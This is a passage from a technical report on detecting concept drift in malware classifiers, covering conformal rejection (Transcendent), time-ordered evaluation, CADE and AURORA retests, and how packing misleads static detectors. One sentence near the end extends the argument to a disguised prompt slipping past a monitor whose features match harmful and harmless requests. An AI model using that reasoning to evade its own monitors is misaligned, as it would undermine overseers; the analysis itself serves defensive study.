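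The inductive version of Transcendent sets aside part of the training data for calibration and trains on the rest. This took 11.5 hours. However, the classifier learns from less data, and the thresholds depend on which apps are in the calibration part. The cross-conformal version divides the data into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each with a different part held back for calibration. Each classifier votes on whether to accept a new app's label, and the majority decides. This took about 36 hours of processor time, though the runs can be done in parallel. A security team can change the number of votes required after deployment. Requiring more votes rejects more apps, and when Barbero and colleagues required all ten, the system eventually rejected everything.

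Another approximation of the original procedure left out a tenth of the apps at a time and took 46 hours. On a sample of Windows programs small enough to run the original procedure, the faster versions lost little performance. Over seven months, the F1 on accepted programs averaged 0.97 for the original, 0.94 for the inductive version and 1.00 for the cross-conformal one.

### Testing detectors in time order

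Malware researchers have often tested detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle a collection of apps, train on nine tenths of it, test on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every app has been in the test set. After shuffling, the training data usually contain relatives of the malware in the test set, including some that appeared later, which a detector in real use could not have trained on.

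*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much difference this makes, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years. The F1 of MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

TESSERACT proposed three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The benign and malicious apps in each test window must date from the same period; otherwise a detector can succeed by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by noticing a function that Android added recently. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware, which the paper estimated at about 10% for Android.

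The share of malware in a test set affects a detector's precision, and therefore its F1. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and raises a false alarm on 2% of benign apps. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it makes 80 correct detections and 18 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 of the apps are malicious, the same detector makes 720 correct detections and 2 false alarms, and its F1 rises to 0.89. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test set with 86% malware.

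To summarise performance over N months, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT). If f_k is the F1 in month k,

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} (f_k + f_{k+1}) / 2

Monthly values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, for example, give an AUT of 0.7. Testing in time order can also change which detector looks best. A neural network that used Drebin's features did about as well as Drebin in cross-validation, but its AUT over the two later years was 0.64, compared with Drebin's 0.58. Regularly retrained classifiers still need such tests, since an extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that they may not perform consistently over time.

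In the original test of Transcend on Android, drift was probably easier to detect than it would be in practice. Jordaney and colleagues simulated drift by combining two separate collections of apps, which made the new malware unusually different from the old. Barbero and colleagues measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 697 in the earlier test and averaged 190 in their own data.

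### Five years of Android apps

Barbero and colleagues collected 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on the apps from 2014, then tested on each of the following 48 months without retraining. The table gives the AUT of the F1 score. The rejected rows cover the apps Transcendent would have quarantined, scored on the labels the classifier would have given them.

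| Apps scored | Rejection based on | Approximate original | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | no rejection | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| Accepted | credibility | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Accepted | credibility and confidence | 0.822 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
| Rejected | credibility | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| All (probability runs) | no rejection | 0.456 | 0.405 | 0.455 |
| Accepted | probability | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |
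| Rejected | probability | 0.410 | 0.426 | 0.410 |

Rejecting apps with low credibility greatly improved the F1 on the rest. The F1 stayed above 0.8 for two years with both the approximate version of the original and the inductive version. Adding a threshold for confidence made little difference except in the inductive version, perhaps because confidence compensates for the smaller calibration set. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) retested Transcendent on newer apps, from 2021 to 2024, and found a much smaller benefit. The F1 on accepted apps rose by 6 to 7 percentage points, and detection declined about as fast as without Transcendent.

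The rejection rate started near the 15% limit and rose each year. Transcendent rejected an average of 26.45 apps a day, nearly a fifth of the dataset's daily average of about 142. The share of malware in quarantine rose as the classifier's performance fell, while the share of benign apps in quarantine stayed fairly stable. Barbero and colleagues took this as evidence that changes in malware, rather than in benign apps, cause most of the decline.

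They also concluded from the zeros in the table that the classifier would have mislabelled every app that these two versions rejected. The zeros don't show this, because F1 ignores correctly labelled benign apps. An F1 of zero means only that the classifier detected none of the malware among the rejected apps. A rule that rejects only apps labelled benign would always score zero, even if most of them were benign. Since malware made up about 10% of the apps and Transcendent rejected nearly 20%, close to half of the rejected apps must have been benign, and perhaps many more. The table doesn't show how many of these the classifier had labelled correctly.

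The F1 on accepted apps has the same limitation. It rises when Transcendent quarantines malware that the classifier missed, but doesn't change when Transcendent quarantines a correctly labelled benign app. The improvement in F1 is good evidence that Transcendent intercepted a lot of missed malware, but it doesn't measure how much of their time analysts spent on harmless apps.

### Credibility compared with probability

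Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities did much worse. They raised the AUT of accepted apps by less than 0.08 in two versions and lowered it slightly in the inductive version. Barbero and colleagues concluded that calculating p-values gives valuable statistical support and is worth the extra computation.

The difference was similar on Windows programs from 2017. When a burst of unfamiliar malware arrived in the sixth month, thresholds on probabilities failed, while Transcendent rejected more programs and made no additional errors. On PDF files from five weeks in 2012, which hardly drifted, thresholds on probabilities worked much better but still rejected too few files.

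The Windows test suggests that any benefit of p-values doesn't come from ranking programs better. In that test, α was the classifier's output probability with its sign adjusted, and Barbero and colleagues used the inductive version, with one fixed calibration set. Within each predicted class, credibility therefore ranks programs in the same order as probability, apart from ties, so a suitable pair of probability thresholds would have reproduced Transcendent's decisions almost exactly. The same is true of the Android SVM if its probabilities rise steadily with distance from the boundary, as they normally do.

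The advantage must then come mostly from where the thresholds lie. One possible reason is that the p-values of correctly labelled calibration apps spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, while a classifier's probabilities may bunch up near the ends. The search drew thresholds at random from the whole range and stopped after 3,000 tries without improvement, so it might easily have missed a narrow band of good probability thresholds. A well-chosen probability threshold for each class might give much of the benefit without p-values.

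The choice of calibration apps also matters. DroidEvolver is an Android detector that updates itself using its own predictions as labels. Its rejection test is much like Transcendent's but compares each new app with a small, fixed-size store of earlier ones. When Barbero and colleagues evaluated DroidEvolver, this test rejected more correct predictions than it kept. They suggest the store was too small to represent the apps in circulation.

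### What a low p-value is evidence of

Transcendent takes its p-values from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that the method's guarantees hold for finite datasets and for any model and data distribution. The main assumption is that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition.

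Suppose a new malicious app is exchangeable with 99 malicious calibration apps. It is then equally likely to have any rank from strangest to most ordinary, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest. The exact p-value counts the new app as one of the group, which would change the 0.04 in the earlier example to 5/101, or 0.0495. If a conformal predictor excludes only labels with a p-value of at most 0.05, the remaining labels have at least a 95% chance of including the right one. The right label must also be one of the known classes, because a family classifier can't include a new malware family in its set.

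Apps from 2018 aren't exchangeable with apps from 2014. Low credibility would be unusual if the exchangeability assumption held, so Barbero and colleagues treat it as a sign that the assumption has failed. They also interpret it as the probability that the new app comes from a different distribution, which is a stronger claim than a p-value can support. A p-value is the chance of a score at least this strange if nothing has changed, while the probability that something has changed also depends on how common drifted apps are.

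For example, suppose 1% of 10,000 apps have drifted, and half of the drifted apps have a p-value below 0.05, compared with 5% of the others. This gives 50 drifted apps and 495 ordinary ones with low p-values, so only 9% of the alarms are due to drift. If 30% of the apps had drifted, 81% of the alarms would be due to drift.

Low credibility can also come from an ordinary misclassification. The conformal guarantee applies to the p-value of an app's true class, while credibility is the p-value of the predicted class. A familiar kind of app that lies just on the wrong side of the boundary, such as the torch app in the earlier table, may therefore get low credibility without any drift.

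A rising rejection rate is much better evidence of drift than any single rejection. If the true rejection rate is 15%, a batch of 1,000 exchangeable apps should produce about 150 rejections, with a standard deviation of about 11, so 190 would be very unlikely. Barbero and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier when the rate rises like this.

Normal p-values don't show that nothing has changed. Barber's *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* makes the general point that a test of a method's assumptions may detect violations only under further assumptions. Transcendent can detect drift only if it changes α, so it misses the case described earlier, a new malware family with the same features as benign apps. With a threshold of 0.15, the system would accept about 850 of every 1,000 such apps as benign, the same share as for apps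 that are benign. All 850 would be errors, and the calibration doesn't limit how many of these apps arrive.

Barbero and colleagues also tested CP-Reject, a method that uses conformal prediction directly to keep the expected number of errors below a limit. On the drifting Android apps, its F1 was about the same for accepted and rejected predictions, so it wasn't separating good predictions from bad ones. It did much better on the PDF files, which fits their explanation that drift breaks the exchangeability CP-Reject relies on. On Android, though, CP-Reject ran on a random forest and Transcendent on an SVM, so the difference between their results may come partly from the classifiers.

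Transcendent has no error guarantee under drift either. Its thresholds met their targets on apps from 2014, but on later apps the rejection rate exceeded the 15% limit and the F1 on accepted apps still declined. When Barbero and colleagues instead chose thresholds that minimized the rejection rate while requiring an F1 of at least 0.8, rejections stayed below 10%, but the F1 started near 0.8 and then fell. Reweighting the calibration data can restore a guarantee under some kinds of shift, but it requires knowing how the distribution has changed.

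## Distance scores for Android malware and the AURORA retest

Transcendent works only as well as its measure of how unusual a sample is. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to learn a better measure from the training data.

### How CADE measures distance

Distances between raw feature lists are not much use here, because an Android app may have more than a thousand yes-or-no features, and with so many dimensions most apps are about equally far apart. CADE first compresses each app with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns the features x into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder is trained to rebuild x from z. In the Android experiments, the encoder reduced 1,340 features to 7 numbers.

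An ordinary autoencoder ignores class labels. CADE adds a contrastive loss, which uses the labels to arrange the compressed apps into tight groups. If x̂ is the rebuilt input and d is the distance between two compressed training apps, the total loss is

L = E‖x − x̂‖² + λ E[penalty for a pair of apps]

where the penalty is d² for two apps of the same class and max(0, m − d)² for two apps of different classes. Training therefore pulls apps of the same class together. It pushes apps of different classes apart until the distance between them reaches m, after which they add nothing to the loss. The constant λ sets how much the grouping counts relative to the rebuilding.

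After training, CADE computes the average position of each class, its centroid, and the distance of every training app from the centroid of its class. Some classes are more spread out than others, so a fixed distance limit would not suit them all. CADE scales by the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme apps hardly affect. For class c, with median distance M_c,

MAD_c = 1.4826 × median of |d − M_c|

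and the score of a new app at distance d_c from each centroid is

A = min_c |d_c − M_c| / MAD_c

CADE flags the app if A is above 3.5, a threshold Yang and colleagues took from common practice. Suppose a class has five training apps at distances 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.9. The median is 1.0, the absolute deviations from it have a median of 0.3, and the MAD is 0.445. A new app at distance 3.0 scores 4.5, so CADE flags it unless it fits another class. An app at distance 2.0 scores 2.25, so CADE does not flag it.

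Because of the absolute value, an app exactly on the centroid also scores 2.25. Apps at the typical distance from a centroid, in any direction, get the lowest scores. Since the score is the minimum over classes, each additional class makes a strange app more likely to lie at a typical distance from some centroid and so score low.

CADE also includes a method for explaining its alarms. The method selects a small set of features and replaces their values with those of a typical member of the nearest class, so that the app moves towards that class's centroid. For FakeDoc, an Android malware family, it selected about 45 features per app, and changing them brought 97.64% of the apps inside the limit. In one example, many of these features were permissions to read and send text messages, which fits a family that makes money by signing victims up to premium text services. On network attacks, the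 same procedure brought only 1.41% of samples inside the limit.

### Finding unseen malware families

The main Android test used 3,317 malicious apps from eight families. Yang and colleagues trained on older apps from seven families and checked whether CADE would put apps from the eighth at the top of a list for analysts. They repeated this with each family held out in turn. CADE's F1 for detecting apps from the held-out family averaged 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend with softmax probability as its strangeness measure and 0.72 for an autoencoder without the contrastive loss.

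These figures assume the analyst stops reading the list at the best point. That point is hard to find without knowing how many new apps there are, though with CADE it was often obvious. When the missing family was Iconosys, nearly all of the first 150 apps on CADE's list belonged to it. Transcend's first 150 included few Iconosys apps, and its best F1 was 0.63.

CADE did worst on FakeInstaller, where precision fell to 82% by the time the list covered the whole family. The false alarms were mostly new variants of two known families, GingerMaster and Plankton, which had few early examples in the training data. An analyst might well want to see those variants, but the test counted them as mistakes.

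A larger test, on 20,613 malicious Windows programs from the security company Blue Hexagon, gave a similar result. With 5 known families in training and 165 unseen ones in the test, the F1 was 0.97. It fell to 0.95 with 10 known families and to 0.87 with 15, compared with 0.76 for Transcend. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to variants within known families, some of which had moved further from their class than the unseen families had. Recall also fell, from 0.98 to 0.80, as expected if extra classes make new programs more likely to resemble a known family.

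Every program in these tests was malicious, and the classifier had to name its family. A classifier trained on seven families will mislabel any program from an eighth, so detecting a program from a new family also detects an error. But a detector that only separates malicious from benign apps can still classify a program from a new family correctly.

Yang and colleagues ran one brief test on such a detector. They trained it on the Drebin collection and applied it to Marvin, a slightly newer collection with about equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, where its F1 was 0.70. They then used CADE to choose 150 apps from a separate half of Marvin, added these with their correct labels to the training data, and retrained. The F1 rose to 0.92, compared with 0.74 when the 150 apps were chosen with Transcend. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen apps, so it doesn't show how much of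 CADE's gain came from its selection and how much from simply adding newer apps.

### The monthly labelling loop

Retraining on a few chosen apps is called active learning, and a security team would repeat it every month. The detector labels the new apps and gives each a suspicion score. Analysts examine the apps with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, and supply the correct labels. The team then retrains the detector with these labels for use the following month.

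Chen, Ding and Wagner designed a detector for this loop in 2023. Their hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC) also learns to place similar apps close together, with malicious apps closer to one another than to benign ones, and apps from the same malware family closer still. Their suspicion score is a pseudo-loss. A new app's training loss would show how badly the app fits what the network has learned, but calculating it requires the correct label, so the pseudo-loss uses the network's own prediction as the label instead.

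Herzog and colleagues give the formula they used for a two-class version. It compares the app with its 1,023 nearest labelled neighbours. Let S be the average squared distance to neighbours that have the app's predicted label, and D the average squared distance to the others. Then

pseudo-loss = max(0, S − 10) + max(0, 20 − D) − 100 log(MSP)

The first term grows when the app is far from its supposed class, the second when it is close to the other class, and the third when the network is unsure. For example, with S = 14, D = 17 and an MSP of 0.95, the terms are 4, 3 and 5.1, which total 12.1. If the MSP were 0.60, the third term alone would be 51.

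Used alone, that third term would rank apps exactly as MSP does, so the pseudo-loss is MSP with two distance terms added. The distance terms help when the network is confidently wrong about an app that lies in an unusual place. But a malicious app gets a low value on all three terms if it lies deep among benign apps and the network confidently classifies it as benign.

### Risk-coverage curves

A strong detector can give the whole loop a high F1 even when the suspicion score chooses poorly which apps to label, so a high F1 doesn't show that the score is good. Herzog and colleagues developed AURORA, a set of tests for the score itself. Its main tool is the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted apps (risk) against the share of apps accepted (coverage). Apps are accepted in order from most to least confident. With a useful score, risk is low at low coverage and rises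 as coverage approaches 100%.

The ten invented programs from the start of the report show how this works. Ordered from highest to lowest MSP, they are A, J, B, C, D, I, H, E, G, F, and the classifier gets J, E and G wrong. Risk is 0 at the first program, rises to 50% at the second, falls to 14% at the seventh, and ends at 30%. The average over all ten positions is 0.248. A perfect ordering would put the three errors last and average 0.065. The difference is 0.183, which AURORA multiplies by 100 and reports as E-AURC, where lower is better.

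If J had been the least confident program instead of the second most confident, the excess would have been only 0.027. One confident mistake therefore accounts for most of the total. This is intended, because a confident mistake stays among the accepted programs no matter how many doubtful ones a team rejects. The excess also depends somewhat on the number of errors, so comparisons are fairest between detectors with similar accuracy.

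### What the retest found

The main dataset was Hypercube, with 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about nine benign for each malicious one. Herzog and colleagues trained on 2021 and ran the labelling loop through the following three years. They used the first six months of the loop to set thresholds and the other 30 for results. They tested 16 combinations of detector and score, with budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month, and ran each five times with different random seeds. They also ran the loop with five of the detectors on three older datasets: AndroZoo, APIGraph and the one Barbero and colleagues assembled for Transcendent.

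DeepDrebin, an ordinary network with two hidden layers, was one of the simplest detectors and used MSP as its score. The table gives its excess risk alongside HCC's and CADE's for budgets of 50 and 400 labels. HCC and CADE each appear with two scores applied to the same predictions.

| Dataset | DeepDrebin, MSP | HCC, MSP | HCC, pseudo-loss | CADE, MSP | CADE, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
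| Hypercube | 5.07 / 4.53 | 6.88 / 5.36 | 6.56 / 7.12 | 7.84 / 7.04 | 8.27 / 8.20 |
| AndroZoo | 5.34 / 2.42 | 1.34 / 0.86 | 1.27 / 0.84 | 5.43 / 3.66 | 5.95 / 3.90 |
| APIGraph | 0.61 / 0.40 | 1.39 / 1.55 | 1.78 / 1.19 | 4.15 / 3.81 | 1.94 / 1.73 |
| Transcendent | 1.42 / 0.66 | 2.73 / 1.80 | 4.47 / 3.55 | 6.11 / 4.11 | 4.65 / 3.77 |

DeepDrebin beat both specialised scores on three of the four datasets at every budget. On AndroZoo, HCC did far better than DeepDrebin on both excess risk and F1 (75.1% against 54.2% with 50 labels a month).

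The paired columns don't show that MSP is the better score. CADE's distance had a lower excess than MSP on the same predictions in eight of the 16 combinations of dataset and budget, including all of those on APIGraph and Transcendent. The pseudo-loss did better than MSP in seven. DeepDrebin's lead must come largely from the network and how it was trained. On Hypercube, Herzog and colleagues trained HCC without family labels and chose the monthly apps by MSP, so they were not testing the full method of Chen, Ding and Wagner.

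On Hypercube, with 400 labels a month, detectors typically got 8.1% of apps wrong, but the error rate was 16.8% among the 1% of apps that CADE's distance ranked as most ordinary. A team would have had to accept about 35% of the apps, starting with the most ordinary, before the error rate fell to that of a random selection. These errors lay at distances typical of a training group, where the score is lowest by design. Missed malware that resembles benign apps would end up there, as would an app that happens to lie at the usual distance from one of the many family centroids.

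Herzog and colleagues ranked apps by the scaled score A, whereas Yang and colleagues had used A only for the cut-off and ranked the flagged apps by plain distance from the nearest centroid. That may explain part of the gap between their results. The larger difference is probably the task, since Yang and colleagues were looking for new families among malware, while Herzog and colleagues were looking for a two-class detector's mistakes.

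No score found most of the mistakes. With a budget of 400, the best score on Hypercube placed 30.6% of a month's errors among its 400 most suspicious apps, while a random choice of 400 would have caught 11.7%. CADE's distance caught 18.0% and the pseudo-loss 17.2%. These figures don't show which apps are best for retraining. A detector may learn little more from fifty near-identical mistakes than from one, and an app it already labels correctly can still be informative. Herzog and colleagues didn't run the loop with randomly chosen apps, so their results don't show how much each score contributes to learning.

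### Scores that wear out

Even with 400 new labels a month, every detector's F1 on Hypercube fell by between 0.81 and 1.61 percentage points a month. F1 fell much less on the older collections, and most detectors improved on AndroZoo.

A score's ability to rank errors can deteriorate separately from the classifier's F1. Herzog and colleagues measured this ability with an AUROC for errors, the chance that a misclassified app gets a more suspicious score than a correctly classified one. For HCC on Hypercube, it held steady with MSP (0.64 in the first six months, 0.65 in the last six), but with the pseudo-loss it fell from 0.62 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on the same predictions. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while its AUROC for errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46, a decline that a team monitoring only F1 would have missed.

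Thresholds also become outdated. Herzog and colleagues simulated rejection by setting a threshold each month that would have produced an average of 400 rejections a month over the previous six months, which requires no labels. When they instead fixed the threshold in the first half of 2022, HCC with the pseudo-loss rejected 1,159 apps a month, or 38% of incoming apps. Monthly adjustment reduced this to 570, still well above the target of 400.

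### When rejecting doubtful apps lowers F1

Rejecting the apps that a detector was least sure about lowered the F1 on the rest in nine of the 16 combinations on Hypercube with 400 labels a month, although it should improve the results. The table shows some of these combinations, with values in percent.

| Detector and score | F1, all apps | Errors in the top 400 | Apps rejected | F1, accepted apps |
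|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, MSP | 38.5 | 30.3 | 9.9 | 31.1 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent | 38.4 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 45.4 |
| HCC, MSP | 39.1 | 27.4 | 10.2 | 25.8 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 43.2 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3 | 18.0 | 12.7 | 42.5 |

(With MSP, CADE fell to an F1 of 2.7%, but so many apps had tied scores that the threshold missed its target badly.)

The scores that caught the most errors often had the lowest F1 on accepted apps. Suppose 1,000 apps include 100 malicious ones, and a detector finds 40 of them, misses 60 and raises 60 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.40. A team can reject 117 apps. If it rejects 25 correct detections, 20 false alarms, 10 missed malicious apps and 62 correctly labelled benign apps, the F1 on the rest is 0.25. If it rejects 30 missed malicious apps and 87 correctly labelled benign ones, the F1 is 0.47. Both choices remove 30 of the 120 errors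 and lower the error rate from 12% to 10.2%, but the first lowers F1 because it also removes 25 correct detections.

Herzog and colleagues also conclude that F1 depends on which predicted class the score marks as doubtful. This helps explain why rejection raised DeepDrebin's F1 with Transcendent but lowered it with plain MSP. Credibility orders the apps within each predicted class much as probability does, so the difference probably comes mostly from how many apps each method rejects from each class, although the two versions had also learned from different labels. In practice, the lost detections may not matter much, because a correctly detected malicious app in quarantine does no harm beyond taking up an analyst's time.

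Rejection usually worked better on the older collections, where it raised the F1 of DeepDrebin and of all versions of Transcendent at every budget. But on AndroZoo with 400 labels a month, rejection cut the F1 of HCC with the pseudo-loss from 84.5% to 51.2%.

### The energy score on a detector with one output

AURORA does not include the energy score, and on many malware detectors it would need care. A two-class detector often has a single output f, positive for malicious and negative for benign, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−f) that the app is malicious. The energy formula needs a logit for each class. The obvious solution is to set the benign logit to 0 and the malicious one to f, so that

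E = −log(1 + e^f)

The table shows the energy for this pair of logits and for two others that give the same probabilities.

| Output f | Probability of malicious | Logits (0, f) | Logits (−f, 0) | Logits (−f/2, f/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | −0.002 | −6.002 | −3.002 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −6.002 | −0.002 | −3.002 |

Higher energy is supposed to indicate a less familiar input. With logits (0, f), energy falls as f rises, so the score flags the apps that the detector scores as most clearly benign. A calculator app that looks like thousands of others in the training data would be among the first flagged. With logits (−f, 0), the same score flags the most obvious malware. Only symmetric logits treat the two classes alike, and they rank apps exactly as MSP does, by how close f is to zero. Herzog and colleagues used that ranking for their linear detectors.

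The three versions differ only in the average logit. Training doesn't determine this average, just as it doesn't in image classifiers, but here the programmer chooses it in a line of code.

The first version would still do well in a rejection test based on F1, because rejecting only apps labelled benign can't lower the F1 on the remaining apps.

### Image methods on network traffic

Network intrusion detection is another test of how well these scores transfer. The data are usually summaries of single connections, with features such as the amount of data sent and the idle time. Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, point out two differences from photographs. Many traffic features have no fixed limits, unlike pixel values, and they appear alongside features that take only a few values. A new attack may also produce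 traffic much like earlier traffic, whereas a new kind of object generally looks new in a picture.

One study applied six detectors from other fields, including ODIN and a version of Mahalanobis distance, to an ordinary neural network trained on known attacks. It tested them on unfamiliar types of attack, some from the same network environment and some from a different one. The detectors detected a consistent share of the new attacks, and simple combinations of certain detectors caught almost all of them. A combination's usefulness depends on its false alarms. If two detectors each flag a different 5% of ordinary connections, a system that raises an alarm whenever either one does will flag 10% of them.

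Detection improved when Corsini and Yang trained the network with a separate class for each type of attack instead of one class for all attacks. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its classes, since a classifier that must tell attacks apart has to keep more detail about them. Detection also improved with an additional loss that pulls each connection towards the centre of its class, much like CADE's grouping. They avoided the usual contrastive methods for images, which compare a picture with cropped or flipped copies of itself, because it is unclear what a harmlessly altered copy of a network connection would be.

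Yang and colleagues had also tested CADE on network traffic, leaving out one of three attacks at a time. CADE's F1 averaged 0.96 and Transcend's averaged 0.65. Transcend's scores varied so widely that it must have detected two of the attacks almost perfectly and missed the third entirely. An average over a few kinds of novelty is therefore little help in predicting how well a detector will handle the next kind.

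In all of these tests, no one had designed the new attacks to evade the detector under test. Corsini and Yang describe a harder case, in which an attacker shapes the traffic until it falls among connections that the model learned as benign. They consider such attacks extremely difficult to detect for any method that relies only on the model and its training data.

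## Packed programs and the causes of malware drift

Obfuscation changes a program's form without changing what it does. Packing is a kind of obfuscation in which a packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a routine that restores it in memory when someone runs it. The simplest packers restore the whole program at once, while the most complex restore one fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction. Static features come from the file on disk, so for a packed program they largely reflect the packer's changes. When malware writers switch to a new packer, the features change even though the malware behaves as before.

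Honest developers also pack their programs, to protect intellectual property, prevent unlicensed copying or stop players from cheating. *PackHero* (2025) cites an earlier study that found known packers in 54% of benign programs and 58% of malware. Android developers more often obfuscate their code by renaming its functions, scrambling the order of its steps or encrypting its text. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) examined over 500,000 apps and found that obfuscation rose by about 13% from 2016 to 2023. More than 90% of the 1,000 most popular apps used it. A detector that treats obfuscation as a sign of malice will therefore raise many false alarms.

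### What classifiers learn from packed files

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, tested how packing affects classifiers that use static features. Their "wild" dataset contained 50,724 Windows programs already in circulation: 4,396 unpacked benign, 12,647 packed benign and 33,681 packed malicious. They then packed these programs with nine widely available packers and one of their own, producing a "lab" dataset of 341,444 files in which the same program appears packed in several ways. Most of the results come from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, with 56,543 features.

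Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on unpacked benign programs and packed malware. It raised false alarms on 2.64% of new unpacked benign programs, but on 23.40% of packed ones. In a more extreme test, all the benign training files came from four packers and all the malicious ones from the other five. When the two groups of packers were swapped in the test data, accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%. The classifier had learned to recognise packers, which is an easy task. Another classifier, trained to name the packer, had a precision and recall of 99.99%.

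Commercial products made similar errors. Six antivirus engines that rely on machine learning and static features flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign programs the researchers had packed. These errors can spread because many researchers take their labels from antivirus products. A packed benign program may be labeled as malware in a training set, and a classifier trained on that set may learn the same error.

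But packing doesn't necessarily remove all the useful information. The table compares classifiers trained on a single packer with classifiers trained on the other eight. Each cell gives the percentage of benign programs flagged as malware, then the percentage of malware missed.

| Packer in the test | Trained on this packer only | Trained on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| PELock | 7.21 / 2.70 | 7.30 / 3.74 |
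| PECompact | 9.93 / 6.02 | 47.49 / 2.14 |
| Obsidium | 5.53 / 4.39 | 17.42 / 3.32 |
| Petite | 3.54 / 3.17 | 5.16 / 4.47 |
| tElock | 6.06 / 8.85 | 43.65 / 2.02 |
| Themida | 6.45 / 3.23 | 6.21 / 3.29 |
| MPRESS | 8.10 / 4.18 | 5.43 / 4.53 |
| kkrunchy | 9.38 / 6.93 | 83.06 / 2.50 |
| UPX | 3.95 / 4.98 | 11.21 / 4.34 |

Some unfamiliar packers caused the classifier few problems, but others caused very serious ones. The classifier had learned to treat the headers of compressed archives stored inside a program as a sign that the program was benign, because these headers were much more common in benign files. Most packers leave the headers readable, but few of the benign files packed with PECompact or tElock contained them, and kkrunchy removes version information that the classifier had also learned to use. Without these signs, the classifier labelled many benign programs malicious.

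OOD detection could help to fix failures like the kkrunchy result. A novelty score might flag the kkrunchy files, and analysts could then label some of them for retraining, as in the monthly labelling loop. The left column shows that a classifier can do well on these files after training on them.

Custom packers, which malware writers often prefer, caused the opposite error. The classifier trained on the lab dataset missed 41.98% of packed malware from the wild dataset (41.84% in the paper's detailed account), while its false alarm rate was only 7.27%. So even if a security team knows that a packer is unfamiliar, it can't assume that the classifier's errors will mostly be false alarms.

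Aghakhani and colleagues built a packer that encrypts the whole program with AES, a standard and very strong cipher. A classifier trained and tested on these files was 72.67% accurate, relying almost entirely on file size and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. Benign programs in this collection happened to be larger. When the researchers removed both features and selected the remaining features from a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

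### Detecting the packer but not the malware

Packing may still be easy to detect when the packer is unfamiliar. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) reports that models trained on a varied set of packers also detected packing by many they had never seen. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) reports that methods built to identify specific packers fail on new or modified ones. These findings are compatible because detecting that a file is packed does not require identifying the packer.

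But noticing the packer may not help anyone to identify the malware. Let x be the features of a program, and suppose that for programs from one packer these features have the same distribution whether or not the program is malicious:

P(x | malicious) = P(x | benign)

Any score s(x) is calculated from x alone, so it must also have the same distribution in both classes. For every threshold t,

P(s(x) > t | malicious) = P(s(x) > t | benign)

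The detection rate then equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC for separating malicious from benign programs is 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of probabilities:

P(malicious | x) = P(malicious)

where P(malicious) is the share of malware among programs from this packer. A larger network or more labelled examples could estimate this share more accurately, but couldn't tell which programs are the malicious ones.

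Suppose a security team receives 200 programs made with a new packer that encrypts everything, and 40 of them are malicious. A novelty score flags 180 of the 200.

| | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 144 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 16 |

Malware makes up 20% of each row. If the same threshold flags only 5% of familiar programs, the score is very good at detecting the new packer, but it doesn't help separate malicious from benign programs that use it. Quarantining the 180 flagged programs would stop 36 malicious ones and delay 144 benign ones, which is what the team should expect from choosing 180 of the 200 at random.

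Barbero and colleagues describe malware with the same features as benign apps, which leaves a novelty score nothing to detect. Here, the score detects the change but does not show whether the program is malicious. The same argument applies to a disguised prompt if the monitor's features are the same for harmful and harmless requests.

Often the two distributions overlap only partly. With equal numbers of malicious and benign programs,

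accuracy = 1/2 + (detection rate − false alarm rate) / 2

The difference in brackets can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The 72.67% accuracy on the encrypted files corresponds to a difference of 0.45, so some information remained. But it came mainly from the size of the programs, and there is little reason to expect benign programs to be larger in every collection.

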